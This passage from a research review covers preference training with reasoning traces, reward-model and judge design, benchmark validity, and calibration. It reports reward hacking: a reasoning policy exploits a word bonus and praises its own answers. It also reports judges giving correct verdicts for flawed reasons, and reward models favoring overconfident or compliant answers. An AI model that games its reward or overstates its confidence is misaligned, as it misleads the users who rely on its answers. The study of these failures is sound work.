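| IFEval (simpler instructions) | 75.6 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 61.2 | 57.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 40.6 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 13.3 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 10.8 |

Most of the improvement in chat came from imitation and preference training without a reasoning trace, which raised the average by 25.7 points. Reasoning added another 8.2 points.

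### Where the advantage comes from

For this model, almost all of the advantage came from reinforcement learning, because the gap after imitation was only 0.9 points. Reinforcement learning widened the gap for Qwen's Instruct model, from 4.0 to 7.4 points. The base models already had an advantage from imitating Gemini's plans, and reinforcement learning narrowed it, from 4.4 to 3.3 points for Llama and from 6.8 to 3.7 for Qwen. But the zero runs show that reinforcement learning can produce an advantage without any imitation. Before training, asking the base models for a trace made their chat scores slightly worse, and after training the reasoning versions led by 5.8 and 5.5 points.

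Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *RRC*, a replication that reused the imitation and reinforcement learning data with a different reward model. After imitation alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 27.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with reasoning and 23.7% without. Preference training with a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model raised these scores to 33.2% and 30.1%, so it helped the reasoning model slightly less. With the best reward method that Wang and colleagues tried, the reasoning model gained 13.9 points and the model without reasoning gained 11.1. Whether preference training increases the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the reward as well as the starting model.

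The trained models use their reasoning traces. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on the reasoning model trained from base Llama, which wrote about 260 tokens of reasoning on average. When they cut its traces off before 128 tokens, its chat average fell from 35.4 to 27.2, below the 32.1 of its counterpart without reasoning. Prompting it to continue past 512 tokens raised the average to 37.5. Its PopQA score stayed between 30.2 and 30.4 throughout, so longer reasoning improved the responses that judges scored but not recall of facts.

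Scoring the trace directly is harder. When the reward model read the trace as well as the response, the average across seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4, probably because the reward model had never learned to judge reasoning. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo et al., 2026) had more success with a separate judge that checked each trace against considerations drawn from preference data. In comparisons scored by GPT-4.1 across five models, the method's win rate against training without the trace reward was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. All of the models reasoned, so these comparisons don't test whether reasoning itself helps.

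### What happens when there is a right answer?

The other six tests in the table have known answers or requirements that a program can check. The reasoning model matched the original Instruct model on two of them, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500, and scored lower on the other four.

The preference reward isn't responsible for all of these losses. PopQA fell from 36.4 to 32.5 during imitation, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 34.0. On IFBench, the drop from 23.8 to 22.1 is about five of 294 prompts, which could easily be chance. The drop on IFEval, from 75.6 to 57.1, is much clearer, and most of it came during reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response followed an instruction such as "do not use commas". A user who sets a firm limit on a decision, such as a budget, also relies on the model to follow this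 kind of instruction.

Some of the other runs also preserved general knowledge less well. With a newer version of the Skywork reward model, the reasoning model trained from base Llama reached a higher chat average, 39.0, but its MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.1 after imitation to 47.7. The counterpart without reasoning scored 55.6. This result is evidence against Bhaskar and colleagues' conclusion that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. The model may have lost knowledge or stopped giving answers in a form the test accepts.

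The model without a trace did better at math, 50.6 to 45.2. One likely reason is that it could still show its working in the response. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the "direct" model from reasoning. The most accurate model they tested gained 2.7 points from reasoning when the baseline was a simple request for a direct answer, and 16.0 points when they started the baseline answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. The matched pairs therefore measure the value of a separate trace before the response, and may understate the value of reasoning in general.

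Reasoning may help little with factual questions, because it can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a benchmark with 72 domains in which reasoning brings little or no benefit, and notes that reasoning can make simple factual retrieval worse.

For decisions, these results support only the claim that a reasoning trace helps a preference-trained model with tasks like drafting an email or planning a trip, where a good result is largely one that readers prefer. They give no reason to expect the same training to make a diagnosis more accurate. The study also didn't test refusals, actions taken with tools, or advice whose consequences someone could check later.

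### Why training on math didn't carry over

Models that had learned to reason from math did poorly on open-ended requests. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored −10.2 on WildBench, while the RLMT models trained from Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version scored 38.1 and 50.4. These models differ in much more than their rewards, but Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which they took one reasoning model after imitation training and trained copies of it on chat prompts, on math prompts with verifiable rewards, or on an equal mixture of the two.

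| Training of the reasoning model | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| + math | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| + chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| + equal mixture | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Math training barely changed the chat scores. The simplest explanation is that a reward for correct final answers contains no information about which of two emails is better. Training on a mixture of math and chat kept most of the gains in both, even though all runs had the same number of training steps and only about half of the mixture's steps were on chat.

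The habits that help with math may also be hard to apply elsewhere. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to label patterns in the traces of Qwen and DeepSeek models. Checking an answer and backtracking from a mistake helped on MATH-500, but the models rarely did either in writing tasks, where they mostly divided the work into parts. It's much less obvious what to check in an essay. After imitation, the best RLMT model tended to outline a response from top to bottom, but reinforcement learning on preferences led it to list the user's constraints first, group related ideas, and return to earlier parts of the plan to revise them.

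### An earlier attempt

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024) had tried a similar idea, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), in *Thinking LLMs*. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write down its thoughts before responding and sampled eight outputs for each instruction. A judge model scored the responses without seeing the thoughts. The highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, including their thoughts, formed a preference pair for DPO. They repeated this for up to four rounds and trained a direct-response model in the same way.

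At first, asking for thoughts before the answer lowered the original model's AlpacaEval score from 24.9% to 17.3%. TPO still trailed the direct model after one round of training, but its best score was higher, at 52.5% compared with 48.4%. Bhaskar and colleagues also saw an initial drop in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 42.0% to 21.8% when they prompted it to plan first. Developers had trained these models extensively to answer directly, so the models needed more training before a trace became useful.

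TPO's advantage was also less consistent than its headline results suggest. On Arena-Hard, its best configuration scored 37.3%, compared with 33.0% for the direct model. But Wu and colleagues tried four combinations of judge, instructions and thought prompt, and TPO's best round beat the direct model's best in only two of them. In one combination, TPO fell to 24.3% by the fourth round, while the direct model reached 33.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the version with the best chat scores solved 70.6%, down from 79.2% for the original model. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved math.

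When Bhaskar and colleagues applied TPO to their own Llama model after imitation training, it averaged 27.0 on chat, compared with 35.4 for RLMT. GRPO without reasoning scored 32.1, so the training method can matter more than whether the model reasons before answering.

### Does it hold for larger models?

The evidence from larger models is less encouraging, but it comes from *R2-Write*'s comparison of existing models, which weren't trained to differ only in whether they reason. On WritingBench, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models scored 79.1 with reasoning and 78.2 without, while DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 79.0 with reasoning and V3.1 scored 78.8 without. The gap between the same Qwen3 models was much larger on the 2025 AIME, a math competition, where they scored 73.9% with reasoning and 24.6% without.

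Model size probably doesn't explain the tiny gains in writing, because the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 also gained less than a point. These comparisons show how much the models' existing traces help with writing, while RLMT trains the traces for open-ended requests. *R2-Write* found that this kind of training can matter. Qwen3-8B scored 78.4 on WritingBench after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 83.8 when it was first trained on traces that criticize and revise a draft, then rewarded for good revisions. The study didn't compare these with a version without reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 8 billion parameters, and none of these later studies trained a larger matched pair.

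### Do the benchmarks only measure taste?

The main objection to the chat results is that the judges were models, mostly OpenAI's, and the reward model may share some of their preferences. If both give higher scores to answers that end with a confident summary, a policy that learns to write one will score higher in training and in testing, whether or not its advice is any better. The tests should measure readers' taste to some extent, since enjoyment is part of what makes a story good, but taste is a poorer guide to whether a travel plan would work.

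Some simple versions of the objection don't explain the gap. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that model judges tend to favor their own outputs. But both models in each pair had imitated the same Gemini responses, so this bias should affect them about equally. Length doesn't explain the gap either, since responses grew by similar amounts during reinforcement learning, 170 words with reasoning and 166 without.

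A more serious possibility is that a trace makes the policy better at finding whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus for any response that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the reasoning model's responses did, compared with 19% for the model without reasoning, which caught up by step 100. Under the normal reward, the reasoning model used fewer bullet points but praised its own answers more often. Its share of responses with self-praise rose by 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the model without reasoning.

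There is also evidence that judges share some preferences. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy trained on one model judge can score very highly with others, including Arena-Hard's, without answering the request well. In the TPO experiments, the kinds of request that seemed to benefit most from thinking changed considerably with the judge. The best RLMT model outscored GPT-4o on WildBench, 50.4 to 46.2, while solving fewer than half of the MATH-500 problems. This more plausibly reflects style and presentation than general ability.

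Human judgments could distinguish between these explanations, but there are very few. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts, apparently doing the ranking themselves, without knowing which model wrote each response. They preferred the reasoning model trained from base Llama to its counterpart 62% of the time (31 prompts to 19). If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

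## Does it help if the reward model reasons too?

In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, the policy reasoned but the reward model didn't. If a response contained a wrong dose or broke a word limit, the reward model had to detect that in one pass over the text. A reward model that writes out its reasoning could work out the dose or count the words before scoring the response, so it might reward correct decisions more reliably. But it might also judge the response superficially and write a convincing justification for its score.

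### How reward models produce a score

A scalar reward model, like InstructGPT's, learns from comparisons and outputs a single number. Its last layer multiplies the vector $h$ computed at the last token by learned weights $w$ to give the score $r = h \cdot w$. It takes little compute to run because it processes each response once and generates no text. However, Pan and colleagues point out that the score comes without an explanation. Training a text predictor to output scores can also distort what it learned in pretraining, which makes it less robust on unfamiliar text.

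A generative reward model, often called a judge, evaluates responses using a language model's ability to write. In the simplest version, the model is asked whether a response is good, and the score is the probability that its next token is "yes". Other judges write an evaluation and then a verdict, often after reading two responses side by side. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this or train one for the purpose.

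Judges take more compute to run than scalar models because they generate their evaluations one token at a time. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, while a scalar model needs only 16 short passes. Judges are also biased by a response's position, though *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement of 10.2 over leading generative reward models on this problem.

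Reward models also differ in how much of a response each score covers. An outcome reward model gives the complete response one score and needs one label per response. A process reward model scores each step and needs a label for every step, so longer solutions take more labeling. Running it needn't take much more compute, since a scalar version can output all the step scores in one pass.

Training often needs a single score, so developers have to combine the scores for individual steps. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used the geometric mean, which gives one bad step more weight than an ordinary average does. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, their geometric mean is 0.68, while their ordinary average is 0.75. However, some process models score each step in isolation and give high marks to later steps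 that build on an early mistake. A correct step is also much harder to define in career advice than in algebra.

### Training a judge with reinforcement learning

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, used GRPO to train judges on expert comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The judge reads a prompt and two responses, lists its reasons in order of importance, and names the better response. In the basic version, the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise, much as in training on math problems, except that a person's choice is treated as the correct answer.

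The study includes results for a scalar reward model of similar size. Both models took RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore differences in style:

| Reward model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (judge trained on verdicts) | 68.7 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 93.6 | 84.9 |

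The judge's advantage came entirely from math and code, where it can work through the problem before comparing the responses. It did slightly worse on chat and safety. Similarly, existing reasoning traces helped policies much more with math than with writing.

Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the two models were built on different language models and trained on different data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scalar reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were better at math than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore come from Qwen's existing math skills.

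A scalar model can also beat a strong reasoning model not specially trained as a judge. On RewardBench 2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 84.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5. Gemini was much better at math (89.8 to 77.6) but much worse at spotting off-topic answers (80.5 to 98.4).

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that guesses which of two responses is better has a 50% chance of being right, so rewarding correct verdicts often reinforces bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models rarely reached correct answers to math problems through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible answers. When models compared two responses, however, they frequently chose the right one but gave a flawed critique.

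Wang and colleagues measure this problem with a score they call rationale consistency. They took explanations by HelpSteer3's experts, had GPT-5 split them into separate reasons, and kept only the comparisons with three to seven reasons. The judge being tested lists its five most important reasons, and another model matches them with the human ones. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a vague remark can't count several times. The score is the average share of human reasons that the judge found.

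In one example, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. The expert also noted that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 found three of the expert's four points and o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emojis and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking how long the ads were.

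Across 19 models, even the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The measure was fairly stable. Two different matching models gave nearly identical scores, and models ranked similarly on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. But a low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are wrong, since they may include valid points that the expert left out. The paper calls the problem "deceptive alignment", which usually means a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal, but the results can be explained without such a goal.

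Training the judge only on verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, although agreement with human verdicts improved during training. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking evidence takes work, and the judge could earn almost the same reward without doing it.

To counter this, the team multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons:

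$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k.$$

Here $n$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match. With a correct verdict, its reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is only about 0.16. A wrong verdict always earns zero. The multiplication matters because when the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

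The combined reward raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. The 30-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 84.9 to 87.1 on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 on JudgeBench, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. On the creative-writing comparisons, however, rationale consistency was 0.24 before training and 0.25 after.

The team then used each version of the judge to train a policy and tested the results on Arena Hard v2. The policy's creative-writing score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the judge trained only on verdicts, and to 69.1% with the judge trained on verdicts and reasons. On hard prompts, it rose from 12.6% to 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, but the confidence intervals for 19.1% and 21.2% overlap. The judge with better reasons therefore probably trained a better writer, at least as measured by the model-graded test. The team didn't train a policy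 with a scalar reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning judge is better than one that only outputs a number.

### Why benchmark scores are weak predictors

Testing a reward model by training a policy is expensive, so developers usually rely on benchmarks such as RM-Bench, which measure how often the reward model ranks a better response above a worse one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the trained policy's performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top models on the original RewardBench.

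Kim and colleagues investigated why, using math problems so that people's disagreements about quality couldn't affect the results. They tested 14 reward models with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. They measured how far the reward model's scores diverged from a true measure of quality, such as whether the selected answers were correct, as $n$ rose to 1,024. This divergence also predicted how well policies did after PPO training. But measuring it took more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so they looked for tests that could predict the divergence with less computation.

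They compared 16 test designs. The table shows $r^2$ for six of them with one of the two policies. An $r^2$ of 1 means the test predicts the divergence perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't predict it at all.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.18 |
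| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one solution in different styles | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row shows how the original RewardBench tested math. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by distinguishing human from machine writing, without checking the math. Making that distinction is much less useful in training, where all the responses to a prompt come from the same policy.

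Better test design doesn't completely solve the problem. Some designs that predicted the divergence almost perfectly were worse than others at predicting PPO results. A strict accuracy test gives credit only if every correct solution outscores every incorrect one, but PPO learns from all the scores, including those of mediocre responses. The study also used small models, and its results were less clear when the team extended it to safety.

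RewardBench 2 uses some of the same improvements. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new requests from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results ($r^2$ of about 0.76).

The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. The team trained the same Tulu policy with 17 different reward models. Those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the training setup. Some higher-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different starting model. Even one built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tulu policy, although both derive from the same pretrained model. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts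 than those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the top model.

Reward models that rank well can also have specific weaknesses. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tested top models from RewardBench 2 on responses in which the policy got the answer from a hint and then wrote a justification for it. The reward models tended to prefer these to responses with genuine reasoning, probably because the justifications were more fluent.

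Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested what information a scalar model's vector $h$ contains. They froze the reward model and trained a small classifier to predict properties such as harmlessness and correctness from $h$. They report that these results correlate strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO. This method could help developers see which qualities a reward model has learned to recognize, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

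### What reward models memorize

Reward models can do well on familiar data by learning facts about how people collected it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter scalar model on 25 subsets of each of two preference datasets. Each pair of responses was in 20 of the 25 subsets. For each pair, they compared how well the models trained with it and the models trained without it predicted the human choice. The memorization score is the difference between the average probabilities the two groups assigned to that choice, so 95% with the pair and 40% without it gives a score of 0.55.

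The first dataset, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models. Apart from how strongly the user preferred one response, the best predictor of memorization was which model wrote each response. The reward models had learned to associate certain models' styles with winning. When a usually unpopular model wrote the better response, they often failed to score it higher unless that pair was in their training data.

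In the second dataset, all the responses to a prompt came from the same model, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. But they did much worse on new choices from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the team found no difference in their English proficiency or the topics they discussed. The team concluded that the reward models had memorized a feature of how the dataset was built.

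The reward models also memorized easy pairs, increasing the score gap on them. This reduces the training loss but helps little with new comparisons. Memorization would be more useful for difficult cases that general rules get wrong, such as those where people preferred a refusal. The models readily learned to favor compliance but had to memorize these exceptions. A policy trained on such scores could learn to comply with requests it should refuse.

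These are only associations, because the team didn't change the reward models' internal workings to establish causes. The individual estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out results per pair, but a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The study didn't include judges that write evaluations, but reasoning might not remove such shortcuts. In the Qwen team's experiment, training only on verdicts also increased the share of reasons that dealt only with style.

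### Letting a reward model find its own mistakes

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tried to fix such errors with a method called REFORM. REFORM uses the reward model to search for responses the model scores wrongly, then adds them to the model's training data.

To find good responses that score too low, the method has a policy trained on the preference data write a response one token at a time. At each token, it considers the policy's five most likely choices and steers towards those that lower the reward model's score, while trying to keep the text readable. To find bad responses that score too high, it does the reverse with a policy trained on flipped preferences. In one case, a response full of typos and random capitals that refused to help with a cyberattack on a bank scored −1.2, while a response that described ways to carry out the attack scored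 2.1.

REFORM searches for variants of responses in only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model separates most easily. It keeps a variant if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other response in the pair. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), this made the two safety datasets about 10% larger. The reward model then had to be retrained from scratch on the combined data, because fine-tuning the existing one on the new pairs reduced its accuracy on one dataset from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to random guessing.

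Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by adding padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters to the preferred responses and measuring how much accuracy fell. The 2026 paper reports an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%, although the earlier version found that the reward model became slightly worse at handling capital letters. On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset and from 63.3% to 62.7% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so those drops amount to about nine and three pairs and could be due to chance. A Gemini model judged policies trained with the new reward model to be as readable as before and slightly less harmful.

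The method doesn't find every kind of mistake or explain the ones it finds. It also assumes that a policy trained on good responses keeps writing good ones while the search pushes it towards responses that the reward model scores low. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this with Gemini and GPT-4 but didn't collect new human labels, so some of the added pairs may teach the wrong preference. Robustness to typos also doesn't help when the reward model misjudges the original text. After REFORM, the reward model still ranked 33% of the unaltered pairs in one dataset and 37% in the other differently from the human raters.

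## Does preference training make factual claims and stated confidence more reliable?

Reward models often can't distinguish true answers from false ones, but their scores can still depend on how certain an answer sounds. This matters because people use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. A doctor might act on a diagnosis given with 95% confidence but order another test at 60%. If the model states 95% every time, the doctor can't tell which diagnoses need another test.

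Preference training may make answers more accurate, but its effect on confidence is less favorable. It reduces some kinds of hallucination (plausible but false statements, such as an invented date of birth). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which RLHF and DPO made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

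### How to measure calibration

A model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to its answer or a number it writes in the response, such as "90% sure". Researchers test calibration by comparing either number with how often the answers are right. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

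The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

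A model's stated confidence can have a low ECE and still not help users choose which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, and one that always gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones scores 1.

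ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model always states 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Reinforcement learning often raises accuracy, so a lower ECE afterwards doesn't necessarily mean the model has become better at judging its own answers.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining encourages calibration. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a certain kind of two-choice question. A model that gives A a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.76, while one that gives it 70% has 0.61, so training moves the probability towards 70%. Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of this argument.

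OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this explanation. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match was much worse after post-training. RLHF was only one of several post-training methods, so the plots don't isolate the effect of the preference reward. They also cover only the probabilities of the answer choices. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that the confidence RLHF models state in words is better calibrated than their probabilities.

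A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. Suppose a pretrained model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but when a user asks for the date, the model gives one, which is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

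There is a proven lower bound on how often a calibrated pretrained model gets arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should give wrong answers about birthdays at least about 20% of the time. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" more often, but it would then be less well calibrated as a predictor of text. Post-training can teach a model to do this, but only if the training rewards it.

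### Why reward models favor confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of each response. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a high score (7 to 10) over the one with a low score (0 to 3), even if the response had lost the original comparison. When the worse response in a pair had a high score and the better one had a low score, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

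Reward models rarely see explicit confidence scores in training, so they have little chance to learn that high confidence makes a wrong answer worse. They may have learned to prefer confident answers from ordinary comparisons, if the better response also tends to sound more certain. Confident wording would then help a reward model predict raters' choices, even when it isn't the reason for those choices.

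To see how this affects a policy, Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO in two ways. One run used ordinary prompts. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could reward the stated number directly. They then tested the models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average stated confidence (estimate) |
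|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 93% |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | nearly 100% |

The last column estimates average confidence as accuracy plus ECE, which is exact if a model is overconfident at every confidence level. Ordinary PPO barely changed the model's confidence. But when the reward model could score the stated number, the policy learned to state nearly 100% every time. When this policy answered GSM8K math problems without step-by-step reasoning, it was right 10% of the time, and its ECE and AUROC match those of a model that always states 10 out of 10.

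Leng and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that even ordinary PPO worsens calibration. They tested each model on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary PPO lowered Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of the 12 comparisons, mostly because accuracy rose. It raised Mistral-7B's ECE on five of the six datasets without step-by-step reasoning, but by less than 0.02 each time. The evidence is stronger for the run in which the model was asked to state its confidence. After that run, Llama's ECE was higher than before PPO in nine of the 12 comparisons.

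The same results suggest that preference training can make factual answers somewhat more accurate. Ordinary PPO raised Llama's accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons. On professional knowledge questions, for example, accuracy without step-by-step reasoning rose from 48.0% to 50.5%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 46.5% without step-by-step reasoning but fell from 41.7% to 41.1% with it.

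DPO can have similar effects on confidence. In Leng and colleagues' tests, the DPO version of Tulu 2 stated high confidence more often than the version trained only by imitation. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that further fine-tuning reduced calibration error in the DPO versions of two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu and Olmo2-7B.

Preference training can also teach a model to hedge too much. InstructGPT, for example, learned to hedge even when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. The direction of the bias depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model.

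### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A verifiable reward can't favor confident wording in the same way, because it depends only on the final answer. But it can encourage guessing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is never the best strategy under such scoring, however unsure the model is.

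But if a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so it's better to abstain. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes a guess worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above $t$. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75% (the preprint lists 2, but its formula gives 3), and a penalty of 9 corresponds to 90%.

Kalai and colleagues want popular benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in each question. Evaluators could then test a model's calibration by checking whether it abstains at the right times, without asking it for a percentage. Stating the threshold would also make comparisons fairer, since the top-scoring model under a hidden penalty for wrong answers depends on the size of the penalty.

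Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, a chat benchmark in which a judge model scores responses using a rubric. Even there, an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair response that contains a hallucination. A peer-reviewed version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

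Benchmarks influence training indirectly, through developers who want high scores, but RLVR applies the same incentive directly to the policy. Suppose GRPO samples 16 responses to a hard question, of which eight abstain and eight guess, two of them correctly. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise, each correct guess has an advantage of 2.65, while each wrong guess or abstention has an advantage of −0.38. The advantages of the guesses add up to a positive number and those of the abstentions to a negative one, so training makes the model guess more often. If wrong answers score −3 instead, each abstention has an advantage of 0.63 and the guesses have a negative total, so the model learns to abstain more often.

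This argument explains why models guess, but not why they sound certain. A program that extracts the final answer gives the same score to "March 7" and "I'm not sure, but perhaps March 7". A preference reward can score them differently, and it can also favor an honest "I don't know" if raters do. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models, like benchmarks, tend to penalize abstaining. This would fit Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models learn to favor compliance more readily than refusal.

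### Do verifiable rewards also cause overconfidence?

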